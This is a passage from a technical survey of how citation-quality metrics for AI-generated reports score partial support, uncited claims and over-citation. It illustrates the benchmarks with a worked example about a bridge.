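Recall is 4/6 = 0.67, up from 0.50 under ALCE, mainly because the opening year now earns credit separately from the cost. Precision is 4/8 = 0.50, down from 0.60, because the evaluator compares source 2 with the claim about tracks and source 3 with the claim about lanes, and both comparisons fail. These are two of the four failed pairs, and neither is due to a flaw in the passage. Both come from S2, the best-cited sentence in the passage.

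Moving [2] and [3] next to their own clauses removes these two pairs, if the evaluator uses the position of the markers. Precision rises to 4/6 = 0.67, and recall stays at 0.67. The remaining failures, the unsupported cost and the source about paint, are real faults in the citations.

| Rule | Original markers: recall, precision | Moved markers: recall, precision |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence (ALCE) | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.60 |
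| Claims with inheritance | 0.67, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.50 |
| Claims with the group of markers that follows them | 0.67, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Claims with only the nearest marker | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.67, 0.80 |

The last rule gives the highest precision because it never tests source 5. *ALiiCE* differs from every row in the table because S1 has only one marker and so stays whole. The year would get no credit, as under ALCE.

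Inheritance also leaves precision partly dependent on sentence boundaries. If the writer split S2 into two sentences, each with its own source, precision would again rise from 0.50 to 0.67. Splitting S1 would not raise precision because both of its claims rely on the same source.

### The case for claims, and the evidence for it

Martin and colleagues object that whole-sentence checks penalise a sentence too heavily when it combines supported and unsupported claims. They add that such checks generally favour unnatural writing made up of short, single-claim sentences. S1 illustrates both points, since ALCE gives it no credit as one sentence but half credit when it is split in two.

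Martin and colleagues tested their framework on reports from RAGTIME, a shared task in which research groups submit systems that write reports from multilingual text. Human assessors had judged whether the cited documents supported each sentence. Martin and colleagues ranked the systems by these judgements and by automatic scores, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The share of supported claims matched the human ranking more closely (tau of 0.79) than ARGUE, an older metric that checks whole sentences (0.66), even though the humans had also judged sentences.

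This result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the unit. ARGUE compares a sentence with each citation separately, so it would reject S2 twice, whereas a claim in MiRAGE needs support from only one of its inherited sources. This difference could explain part of the gap. The comparison on RAGTIME did not include ALCE, which would have been a closer match because it pools the sources for each sentence.

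Results for video were weaker. Martin and colleagues had three versions of a system write articles on ten topics, and annotators judged whether the videos supported each claim. The claim-based citation score had a tau of 0.27 with these judgements, compared with −0.09 for ALCE and −0.03 for ARGUE. Its tau with annotators' ratings of overall article quality averaged −0.10. Model judges are also worse at checking video. The best model tested was right about 70% of the time when claims relied on both sound and images. Martin and colleagues conclude that claims are the right unit for both text and video, but their evidence is much stronger for text.

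### How much of the source to cite

A sentence cited for a small claim can include irrelevant text and still lack the context needed to check the claim. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Asked when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site, a system answers "1981" and cites a sentence that begins "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981, the reef faces threats". More than half of the sentence is about those threats, and nothing in it identifies the reef. The researchers propose citing only the clause with the date, along with an earlier clause that names the reef. In their 800 hand-annotated examples, the right citation was one whole sentence in 15% of cases, part of a sentence in 35%, and several separate pieces in 50%. They chose the examples to cover all three situations, so these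 shares don't show how common each one is in practice.

Models find it difficult to cite the exact text that supports a claim. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, had two small models follow every claim with a document identifier and a verbatim quotation, so that the judge doesn't have to search for the evidence. On biomedical questions, Qwen3-8B scored 58.1 for choosing the right documents but only 6.2 for quoting the right text. Some of the errors were copying mistakes. On ASQA, replacing inexact quotations with the most similar text in the cited document raised the quotation score from 12.8 to 61.9. The scores measure overlap with annotated evidence, so a model also loses points for quoting a different passage that supports the claim equally well.

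Wang and colleagues found that chunks of four to eight sentences produced the best citations in 12 of their 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text. In the other four, the best size was 16 to 32 sentences. Larger chunks did not make the answers noticeably worse. Moving from single sentences to the size with the best citations changed the correctness of answers by between −2.3% and +4.4% across the four models.

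Citation F1 peaks at intermediate chunk sizes because chunk size affects precision and recall differently. When the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, cited 16 to 31 sentences for a statement, precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence chunks to 0.85 with 16-sentence chunks. Models often find the right area of a document but miss the exact sentence, which a larger chunk is more likely to include. Recall, which depends on whether all the cited text together supports the statement, fell at the largest chunk size in 14 of the 16 combinations. Wang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text in large chunks distracts the model from the evidence.

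Some of the rise in precision comes from how precision is measured. A chunk counts as correct if it contains anything relevant, which is more likely for a longer chunk. Wang and colleagues reply that this leniency could not make recall fall. That explains why the largest chunks are a poor choice, but not how much of the improvement from one sentence to eight is real. Recall, which the leniency does not affect, is better evidence of a real improvement, since it also peaked at eight-sentence chunks for the two largest models.

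The best size depended on the task as well. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-70B did best with 16-sentence chunks when summarising government reports, where the evidence runs over long passages. It did best with four-sentence chunks when answering questions that require combining separate facts from Wikipedia. Chunk size can also change how models rank. For statements in the same range, GPT-OSS-120B came last of the four models with two-sentence chunks and first with 16-sentence chunks.

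Wang and colleagues did not measure how long checking takes, although developers usually choose short citations because people can check them quickly. They found that the single-sentence format seldom produces one well-chosen sentence. For statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences in total, models using this format listed about nine separate sentences, and the judge considered only 30% to 39% of them relevant. A reader would have to look up all nine to find the roughly three that are relevant.

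## How is a partly supported sentence scored?

S1 in the bridge passage has a source for the year but not for the cost. It gets 0 under ALCE's all-or-nothing rule and half a mark under MAVIS and TREC. If an evaluator extracts claims, it counts as one supported claim out of two.

The half mark and the separate verdicts agree on S1 only because one of its two claims has support. If the writer added three more facts to the sentence, such as a length, a height and the number of towers, the half mark would stay at 0.5 whether source 1 confirmed all three or none.

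| Method | Credit for S1 | Recall of the passage | S1 with three more supported claims | S1 with three more unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Half mark | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Separate verdicts | 1 of 2 claims | 0.67 | 4 of 5 claims | 1 of 5 claims |

A single claim can also be partly supported. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci et al., 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to rate each claim in 1,485 articles about people on a scale from −1 (refuted) to 1 (fully supported). It scored each sentence by either averaging its claims' ratings or multiplying them, counting negative ratings as 0. If every rating is 0 or 1, multiplying gives the all-or-nothing score and averaging gives the share of supported claims. Multiplying penalizes intermediate ratings heavily, since three claims rated 0.9 give a sentence score of 0.73. Most ratings were close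 to 0 or 1, and 26.5% of the claims in the body of the articles had no support from their cited sources. This suggests that a partly supported sentence usually combines supported claims with unsupported ones, as S1 does.

### Why longer sentences score lower

Suppose the cited sources support each claim independently with probability 0.9. A sentence with *n* claims is then fully supported with probability 0.9ⁿ. If partial support earns half a mark, the sentence's average score is 0.9ⁿ plus half the probability that some but not all of its claims are supported.

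| Claims in the sentence | Share of claims supported | Average score, all or nothing | Average score, half marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

Two systems that source their claims equally well can have very different sentence-level recall if one writes longer sentences. Giving partly supported sentences half marks reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. As sentences get longer, nearly all of them contain at least one supported and one unsupported claim, so the average score moves towards 0.5. This raises the score of a system that supports few of its claims. If 20% of its claims have support, its average half-mark score is 0.20 with one claim per sentence and 0.34 with five.

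This result depends heavily on the assumption that the claims are independent. If the claims in a sentence always pass or fail together, a five-claim sentence has full support with probability 0.90, the same as a single claim. If no two claims ever fail in the same sentence, the probability falls to 0.50. Real text should lie between independence and the case where all claims pass or fail together, because claims in one sentence often rely on the same source, and citing the wrong page then removes the support for all of them.

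### Partial support in Wikipedia

*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an early study of partial support, collected sentences from Wikipedia along with the web pages they cite. GPT-3.5 split each sentence into claims, and paid annotators decided whether the pages supported each claim fully, partly or not at all. A program then labelled each sentence supported if all its claims were supported, unsupported if all were unsupported, and partly supported otherwise.

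The table gives the results for the development set. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

| Unit | Full support | Partial support | No support | Recall, all or nothing | Recall, half marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% | 33% | 60% |
| Claim | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% | 56% | 65% |

Both rows use the same text, sources and annotators' verdicts. With all-or-nothing scoring, changing the unit from sentence to claim raises recall by 23 percentage points. When partly supported sentences get half credit, the difference is less than 5 points. Most of the gap here therefore comes from giving those sentences no credit.

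These sentences were harder than most. Kamoi and colleagues excluded sentences with only one claim, sentences with more than six, and sentences that an entailment model judged fully supported, which left 16.3% of the original collection. The gap between sentence-level and claim-level scores would be smaller in text with simpler sentences, and it would disappear if every sentence contained one claim.

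After sentences were split into claims, nearly a fifth of the claims still had only partial support, and annotators marked about a quarter of the words in those claims as unsupported. Claim-level evaluators therefore still have to choose between all-or-nothing scoring and half marks, although the choice affects fewer units.

The development set contains 949 claims from 349 sentences, or about 2.7 per sentence. If each claim independently had a 55.8% chance of full support, about 20% of the sentences would be fully supported, and at most 26% for any mix of two-claim to six-claim sentences with that average. The actual share was 33%. Sentences with no support were also more common than they would be if claims were independent, at 12.3% against a maximum of about 6%. Verdicts on claims in the same sentence therefore tend to agree, so the calculation with 0.9 probably exaggerates how quickly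 scores fall as sentences get longer.

### A generous rule for citations and a strict one for sentences

An evaluator can also treat partial support differently in precision and in recall. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests systems on writing a scientific paper's related-work section from its abstract. It counts a citation as precise if the source supports at least one claim in the sentence. It counts a sentence towards recall, which it calls "claim coverage", only if the cited sources support every claim in the sentence.

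Two changes relax the strict rule for sentences. Sources cited in nearby sentences can help support a sentence, and the main results use a window of one sentence on either side. The abstract counts as an unwritten citation for every sentence, since the system was given it.

In the bridge passage, four of the five citations support at least one claim, so precision is 4/5 = 0.80. Only the source about paint fails. ALCE also rejects source 1, which lowers precision to 0.60. Recall is 2/4 = 0.50 under both rules. The window doesn't help S1 or S4 because none of the neighbouring sources mentions the cost or the traffic. If source 2 gave the cost, S1 would pass, although a reader who followed S1's only citation marker would not find the cost there.

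The mixed rule has a clear advantage for a sentence like S1 because the missing cost lowers only recall, and the citation still gets credit for supporting the year. Under ALCE, the missing cost lowers both recall and precision.

However, the judge's instructions don't fully match this definition. Patel and colleagues print one prompt for both measures, under which the judge must decide whether the references "sufficiently support all aspects of the claim". If the judge read this wording literally and received a whole sentence as the claim, with one source at a time, only source 4 would pass. Precision for the bridge passage would then be 1/5 = 0.20 instead of 0.80.

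OpenAI's deep research system scored 0.399 for precision and 0.138 for recall on the benchmark's 63 papers from 2025. A simpler search agent using Claude Opus 4 scored 0.701 for precision and 0.760 for recall. Partial support would produce low recall with higher precision, but so would sentences with no usable citation, and the two scores alone can't distinguish these causes.

Patel and colleagues also varied the window from zero to five sentences on each side, and recall rose for every system as the window grew. They warn that wide windows make a report harder to check because the supporting citation may be far from the claim. A narrow window is easier to justify because, as Walden and colleagues point out, human writers often cite a source once for several sentences.

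### When the sources support every part but not the whole

Scoring a sentence by its claims assumes that sources that support every claim also support the sentence. One of the prompts in *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported statements, includes the explicit rule that a statement is supported if the document entails all its components. The sentence labels in *WiCE* rely on the same assumption.

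The best argument against splitting is that this assumption can be false. Another invented sentence about the bridge is "Traffic doubled because the council abolished the toll." A simple split produces two claims, that traffic doubled and that the council abolished the toll. If a source reports both events but attributes the extra traffic to a new housing estate, both claims pass even though the source contradicts the sentence's main point.

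Contrasts and comparisons can disappear in the same way. "The bridge was cheap for its size" compares its cost with that of similar bridges, but separate claims about its cost and length omit that comparison. A research report that reconciles many sources is likely to have more such sentences than a short biography, so the problem should matter more for deep research agents than for the systems that early claim-based methods evaluated.

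*VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often extraction loses such information. Four annotators examined 451 facts that an earlier method, SAFE, had extracted from model answers to real users' questions. On average, SAFE extracted 24.5 facts per answer and missed 1.24 relations of time, cause or condition. In an answer about the price of gold, for example, the word "making" indicated a cause that none of the extracted facts included.

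The annotators also found that 12.68% of the extracted facts were incomplete, and about half of these had lost a condition. For example, the answer about gold said the price could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted fact included only the drop. A source that supports the original sentence may not support this stronger claim, so the evaluator could reject a good citation, which is the opposite of the error in the toll example. Many of the defects counted in these figures may have had no effect on the verdict.

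The obvious remedy is to extract the relation as a separate claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts the model to list the relations in a sentence before splitting it, including causes, time order, comparisons, negations and who said what. Each claim must mean the same alone as it did in context. *VeriFact* uses three language models to check the extracted facts for incomplete or missing ones. A model then rewrites the incomplete facts and adds facts for the missing relations. This reduced the number of missing facts by only 37%.

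Adding the causal relation as a claim also changes the score. The toll sentence would then have three claims: traffic doubled, the council abolished the toll, and abolishing the toll caused traffic to double. If the source reports only the two events, the sentence would score 2/3, although a strict judge of the whole sentence would give it 0.

*TRUST Agents* (2026), a system for checking news claims, uses a language model to extract a statement's separate claims, a logical formula that connects them and a list of causal links. For "The policy reduced unemployment and increased wages in 2024", the formula requires every claim to be true. The system lists causal links separately because two events can both happen without one causing the other. If the model fails to produce a valid split, the system checks the whole statement as one unit.

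A judge that checks the whole sentence can also miss a false relation. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. The sentence says that a gene variant, APOE4, increases two processes in nerve cells, "causing" certain neurons to degenerate. Its reference label is "refute", but the judge accepted the sentence as a whole. When the sentence was split into claims, the judge accepted those about the two processes and rejected the one about degeneration. *CREDENCE* describes several supported claims hiding one contradicted claim as the most common type of failure on the dataset.

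The example also shows that splitting a sentence into claims can easily change a relation. The two increased processes cause the degeneration in the original sentence, but APOE4 causes it in the extracted claim, so the judge checked a slightly different causal claim.

For text with many causal claims and comparisons, an evaluator could combine the two units by checking each claim separately, then checking the full sentence if all its claims pass. The second check would catch the toll sentence, and S1 would still get credit for its year. This method would require more calls to the judge, and it would only help if the judge could detect relations in long sentences, which the judge in the APOE4 example failed to do.

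### Claims that matter more than others

Another objection to separate verdicts is that they usually count equally. In the toll sentence, two supported background facts outweigh one unsupported explanation, even if the reader asked why traffic increased.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of counting every claim equally, using answers to 6,733 questions. A language model wrote a long answer to each question, and a model then changed the most important piece of information and almost nothing else. One altered answer called Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. FActScore, a common method, extracts an answer's claims and reports the share that trusted sources support. Its scores for the altered answers were only about 5–7% lower, although these answers were wrong on the main point.

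Their alternative has a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important for the question, and calculates the share of vital claims that have support. For questions with a single correct answer, the original responses contained an average of 22.4 claims, of which 4.3 were vital. One false vital claim would therefore lower the score by about 4 percentage points if all claims counted, and by about 23 if only the vital ones did. A stricter version flags the whole response if any vital claim lacks support.

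Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use continuous weights instead of labels. A judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for its salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The program subtracts 1 from each rating and divides by 4, so that both run from 0 to 1, and adds them in chosen proportions:

importance = α × relevance + β × salience

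These weights apply to facts that a good answer should contain, and the score shows how much of that material the answer covers. When Jafari and colleagues check the answer's own claims, they still count them all equally. Their method is therefore only a partial reply to the objection, but the same formula could weight the claims in citation recall:

weighted recall = total importance of supported claims / total importance of all claims

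Suppose α and β are both 1 and a reader asks what the bridge cost. The judge gives the claim about cost a 5 on both scales, for a weight of 2, and gives the other five claims a 2 on both, for a weight of 0.5 each. The four supported claims have a total weight of 2 out of 4.5, so recall is 0.44 instead of 0.67. If the reader had asked when the bridge opened, the claim about the year would have the weight of 2, and recall would be 3.5/4.5, or 0.78.

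The weights create new problems. A claim with the lowest rating on both scales has a weight of 0, so a system could add any number of unsupported minor details without lowering its score. Counting only vital claims has the same effect. The ratings also add another source of error because they come from a model, and they require a question to compare the claims with. A broad request such as "write a report on the bridge" gives little basis for ranking the cost above the number of lanes.

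The objection also applies to whole-sentence scoring, which usually counts all sentences equally. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a sentence loses all its credit whether the unsupported part is an important claim or a minor detail.

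## How are claims without a citation counted?

S4 in the bridge passage, "Traffic has doubled since 1990", has no citation, so a judge has no source to compare it with. Recall is the number of supported units divided by the number of units counted, and evaluators disagree about whether S4 belongs in the second number. They use four rules:

| Rule | What happens to S4 | Recall by sentence | Recall by claim |
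|---|---|---|---|
| Give every uncited unit 0 | It counts as a failure. | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Leave out units that need no citation | It states a specific fact, so it needs a citation and scores 0. | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Accept a citation from elsewhere in the text | The judge checks it against nearby sources, and none mentions traffic. | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Examine only cited units | Nobody examines it. | 2/3 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

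Three of the rules agree because S4 states a specific fact and has no source in the passage. They would disagree in other cases. If S4 were "The next section covers traffic", an evaluator who leaves out units that need no citation would drop it, and sentence-level recall would rise to 0.67. If source 4 also reported the growth in traffic, an evaluator who accepts citations from neighbouring sentences would count S4 as supported, and recall would be 3/4 = 0.75.

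### Giving every uncited sentence a zero

ALCE uses this rule. Liu and colleagues exempt very few statements. They argue that a model may be wrong about anything, and that what seems obvious to one reader may not to another.

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, object that ALCE is too strict, because some sentences are common sense, such as "Humans can walk but cannot fly", and others only announce what comes next. Their alternative checks each uncited sentence against all the passages the model received. If the passages together do not entail the sentence, the program drops it from the average. If they do, the sentence scores 0 in the average, because the model could have cited them.

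This rule needs no judge to decide which sentences require a citation, but it treats invented claims the same as common knowledge. A model therefore loses credit for failing to cite a real source but not for making something up. Suppose the model that wrote the bridge passage had received only the five sources. None of them mentions traffic, so the program would drop S4, and recall would rise from 0.50 to 0.67. If one of the sources had confirmed the growth in traffic, S4 would have stayed in the average, and recall would have been 0.50.

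The change had little effect on recall for the answers that Qian and colleagues tested. They calculated both versions of recall for seven models on three datasets, and again for six of the models after fine-tuning. The new version was higher in all 39 comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.1 percentage points, with a median of just over 1. These increases imply that the program dropped at most about 8% of any model's sentences. Long reports contain more introductions, transitions and conclusions than these answers, so the choice of rule could affect their recall more.

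### Accepting a citation from elsewhere

Writers seldom repeat a citation after every sentence that relies on it. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for expert reports, therefore sorts claims by whether they need outside evidence and where the citation for that evidence appears:

| Class | Type of claim |
|---|---|
| A | The sentence contains a citation. |
| B | The citation is elsewhere in the same paragraph or section. |
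| C | The citation is in an earlier paragraph or section. |
| D | The claim only recaps or introduces other parts of the report. |
| E | The claim needs no citation, for example because it is common knowledge. |
| F | The claim needs a source, but the report gives none. |

In a report on solar cells, for example, a sentence with a citation says that some cells have exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence attributes the increase to layers of different materials and has no citation marker, so it belongs to class B. A later claim that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane has no source anywhere, so it belongs to class F, like S4.

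In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, 62.5% of the claims in classes A to C had their own citation marker, and the other 37.5% relied on a citation elsewhere. A language model identifies the earlier sentence that such a claim depends on, and the claim inherits that sentence's citations. DeepScholar-Bench accepts every citation within a fixed distance of the claim. Han and colleagues compared the two approaches on 131 claims. About 71% of the citations the language model chose were correct. Fixed-distance windows found up to 93% of the correct citations but also collected many irrelevant ones.

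Han and colleagues argue that a wrong link does little harm, because a claim passes only if the source supports it. This requirement limits undeserved credit, but a well-supported claim can still fail if the model links it to the wrong sentence.

DEER's main support score divides the number of supported claims by the number of claims in classes A to C, so class F is not in the denominator. The bridge passage would score 4/5 = 0.80. If the model had assumed that S4 relied on the sources in S3 and put it in class B, the judge would have rejected the claim and the score would be 4/6 = 0.67. A claim with no source can therefore lower the score less than a claim with a bad source. Evidence coverage, a separate measure, is the share of all claims that fall in classes A to C, which is 5/6 for the bridge passage. Class F claims lower it, but so do harmless recaps and common knowledge.

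### Examining only cited statements

DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, follows this rule. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, have a language model extract pairs from each report, each consisting of a statement and the web address cited for it. The model merges pairs that repeat the same fact from the same page, then judges whether each page supports its statement. This produces two measures:

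citation accuracy = supported pairs / all pairs, averaged over the tasks

effective citations = average number of supported pairs per task

A report with no pairs gets an accuracy of 0. In any other report, uncited statements have no effect on either measure.

If the model extracted the eight claim–citation pairs that inheritance produces for the bridge passage, accuracy would be 4/8 = 0.50, with four effective citations. Adding ten uncited sentences would change neither number. Deleting every marker except [4] would raise accuracy to 1.00, although five of the six claims would then have no source. Only the drop in effective citations, from four to one, would show the loss.

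The number of effective citations depends on the length of the report as well as on how thoroughly it cites. GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 88.4% and 4.8 effective citations per task, while Gemini's deep research agent had 81.4% and 111.2. Neither measure shows how much of a report has no source. Du and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on 100 pairs. The judge agreed with 96% of the annotators' "support" verdicts and 92% of their "not support" verdicts, but this check could not reveal problems with statements that never became pairs.

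*ResearcherBench* (2025) fills this gap with a second score. Its "faithfulness" is the share of cited claims that their sources support, and its "groundedness" measures how much of the report has citations. If each claim in the bridge passage gets one verdict, faithfulness is 4/5 and groundedness is 5/6. Their product is 4/6, the same as claim-level recall when every uncited claim scores 0. Reporting the two scores separately shows whether a system cites sources that don't support its claims or leaves too many claims uncited.

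*ReportBench* (2025) counts uncited statements. OpenAI's deep research system averaged 88.2 cited and 38.9 uncited statements per report, and Gemini's averaged 96.2 cited and 49.6 uncited. The sources matched 79% of OpenAI's cited statements and 73% of Gemini's. If every uncited statement scored 0, these figures would fall to about 55% and 48%. That scoring is probably too harsh, because some uncited statements would not need a source.

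Instead, ReportBench checks the uncited statements using models that can search the web, which rated 96% of OpenAI's and 92% of Gemini's correct. This tests only whether a statement is true, so S4 would pass if traffic on the bridge had doubled, even though a reader would have no source to check.

### Why sentences in real reports lack support

A missing citation can mean that the writer invented a fact or that a citation marker got lost. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, separated these cases in three open-source research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each system, some agents search the web, summarise pages or write notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. The researchers ran the systems on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench and logged what each agent read and wrote.

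Their recall test combines two of the four rules. GPT-5 mini first discards sentences that need no citation. Using a version of DEER's prompt, it then sorts the rest into classes A to F to find any citations elsewhere in the report that cover them. Finally, it judges whether the sources support each sentence. Recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes. The researchers ignored these citations because they mean nothing to a reader.

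Hirsch and colleagues then used the logs to trace each failure to its origin, and they report these failures by type of error rather than by class. S4 could be any of three types:

- If none of the orchestrator's notes mentioned the traffic, S4 would be a hallucination.
- If a note mentioned it without a source, the error would be "uncited input reliance".
- If a note gave a source and the orchestrator dropped it, the error would be "uncited output".

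A fourth type, "insufficient citations", applies to sentences that cite only some of the sources they need.

All of these errors lower recall equally. In one case, a sentence in AI-Q's report described Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 policy of keeping most of its major holdings. The sentence had no citation, although the note it was based on cited that year's shareholder letter.

In AI-Q's reports, 200 errors originated with the orchestrator. About 48% of these were uncited outputs and 30% were hallucinations, so the most common error was losing a citation the system already had. After the researchers added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without citations, the share of uncited outputs fell to 13%. On 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, but the standard errors were 3.9 and 3.2 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

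In TrajectoryKit, by contrast, hallucinations made up 95% of errors, and the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Telling such a system to cite more would probably not help much.

### When only half a sentence has a citation

Suppose the writer had joined S3 and S4: "A Leeds firm designed it [4][5], and traffic has doubled since 1990." The passage would still contain six claims and five citations, but every sentence would have a citation.

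| Check | Status of the traffic claim | Recall if uncited units score 0 | Score if only cited units count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | Part of a cited sentence that fails | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Claims with inheritance | Cited but unsupported | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Claims with only the markers that follow them | Uncited | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

A sentence-level evaluator judges the sources inadequate for the sentence as a whole, so the claim about the Leeds firm loses credit too. If each claim inherits the sentence's citations, the Leeds claim keeps its credit, but the traffic claim is assigned sources 4 and 5, which the writer may never have meant to cite for it. The score then includes two bad citations when the real fault is a missing one. Only the positional check identifies the traffic claim as uncited. However, if the evaluator examines only cited units, the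 traffic claim is then left out of the score, which makes the passage look better.

Some positional methods would miss this gap. Cao and Wang's rule gives every claim its nearest citation, so the traffic claim would get source 5. *ALiiCE* would not split the sentence because the sentence has only one group of markers. To find the gap, a rule has to apply each marker only to the text before it.

Even that rule fails if the writer reverses the clauses, as in "Traffic has doubled since 1990, and a Leeds firm designed the bridge [4][5]." The markers follow both claims and could apply to either or both. Preparing the text for scoring can also remove evidence of which claim a marker supports. For the chat models with web search, Du and colleagues moved all citation markers to the ends of sentences before scoring. If the writing model marks the span each citation covers, the evaluator doesn't have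 to guess which claims it supports.

### Deciding what needs a citation

An evaluator who excludes units that need no citation must first decide which units those are. *Citation Needed* (Redi, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) studies how Wikipedia editors make this decision and describes it as highly dependent on context. Its reasons for not citing a claim include that the claim is common knowledge or describes the plot of the book or film the article is about. Two others are that the claim is already cited elsewhere in the paragraph or article, and that it appears in the introduction and is sourced later. In the last two cases the claim still needs evidence, so an evaluator who excludes it never checks whether the source supports it.

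Human annotators can be consistent when the rule for what needs verification is broad. In the study by Liu and colleagues, they agreed 94.6% of the time on whether a statement needed it. But almost every statement needed verification under that rule, so annotators who said yes by default would also have agreed most of the time.

Judging which of two sentences needs a citation more is harder. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked people and 11 models to make this judgment for 2,596 pairs of Wikipedia sentences. The best model made the same choice as the person 62.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Only one person judged each pair, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed, and that rate may not be much higher than 62.7%.

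Most models chose sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged "citation needed" up to 27% more often than people did. All of them chose sentences with numbers less often than people did, by up to 23%, although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were within 2% of the human rate. A judge with this bias might decide that a sentence like S4 needs no citation, which would raise the passage's recall from 0.50 to 0.67.

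Written instructions can also conflict on which claims need evidence. The first prompt that Hirsch and colleagues use exempts conclusions and inferences drawn from earlier parts of the report, but their prompt for classes A to F requires evidence for a report's conclusions and findings. Because the more lenient prompt is applied first, some of a report's most important sentences may never reach the second.

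Published figures on reliability seldom isolate this decision. Hirsch and colleagues had two annotators from a pool of four label each of 50 sentences. Cohen's kappa was 0.71 across six labels, only one of which was "no citation needed". For DEER, the model that sorts claims had an F1 of about 68 on all six classes and 79 when Han and colleagues merged the classes into two groups, A to C and D to F. Merging puts unsourced facts in the same group as common knowledge, so the second figure does not show how often the model confuses them.

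## How is over-citation detected?

S4 has no citation, while S3 has one more than it needs. To find surplus citations, an evaluator must decide whether each source contributes anything to the text that cites it. A sentence with several citations may contain any of these:

- A source that adds nothing. S3 cites source 5, which is only about paint.
- Sources that each support a different part. S2 cites source 2 for the lanes and source 3 for the tracks.
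- An extra source that repeats good support. If source 5 also named the Leeds firm, S3 would have two sources for one fact.

Only the source about paint is clearly an over-citation. Removing source 2 or source 3 would leave part of S2 without evidence. Researchers disagree about whether repeated support is a fault. The choice of unit matters because a source can be useless for one claim but essential to the sentence that contains it.

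### Sources that support different parts of a sentence

ALCE accepts both of S2's citations, because the sentence loses its support if either is removed. This is the right verdict.

If an evaluator scores every claim–citation pair under inheritance, two of S2's four pairs fail, so the sentence appears to have surplus citations when it has none. The failing pairs exist only because of the inheritance rule, since the writer never cited source 2 for the tracks or source 3 for the lanes.

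The error grows with the number of sources. If each of a sentence's *n* sources supports a different one of its *n* claims, only *n* of the *n*² source-claim pairs are supported, so precision is 1/*n*. A sentence that combines five sources this way would score 0.20, although ALCE would count all five citations as precise.

Of the four failed pairs in the bridge passage, only the Leeds firm with source 5 is over-citation. The pair in S1 fails because the cost is missing a source, but source 1 is still needed for the year. Deleting every citation that appears in a failed pair would remove all the citations except [4].

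Martin and colleagues avoid these false alarms by averaging over claims instead of pairs, but their average can't detect real over-citation either. If the writer also attached the paint source to S1 and S2, the score would stay at 4/6. They also describe an optional version that weights sources by quality, partly because a reader might prefer a few informative sources to many weak ones.

*ALiiCE* also avoids the false alarms in S2, because it tests each source only against the text that its marker covers.

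### Useful citations that the sentence test rejects

ALCE's test makes a different mistake when sources overlap. Gao and colleagues describe a statement that cites passages 2, 4 and 5. Passages 4 and 5 together support the whole statement, and passage 2 supports part of it. The test marks passage 2 as irrelevant because it isn't sufficient alone and the other two passages are sufficient without it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty is wrong because passage 2 does support part of the statement.

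The same mistake would occur in S2 if the writer added a sixth source, a guidebook that mentions the six lanes: "It carries six road lanes and two railway tracks [2][3][6]." Under ALCE, source 6 is irrelevant because sources 2 and 3 are sufficient without it, and source 2 is now irrelevant because sources 3 and 6 are sufficient without it. Only source 3 still counts as precise, and the passage's precision falls from 0.60 to 2/6 = 0.33. An editor who deleted both rejected citations would leave the lanes without a source.

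Qian and colleagues also point out that ALCE can reject two sources that contain the same information. This happens only if the shared information covers part of the sentence, since ALCE accepts any source that supports the whole sentence alone. Under their replacement rule, a citation is relevant if it meets either of these conditions:

(a) It supports the sentence alone.

(b) It completes the support when added to a group of the other citations that is insufficient without it.

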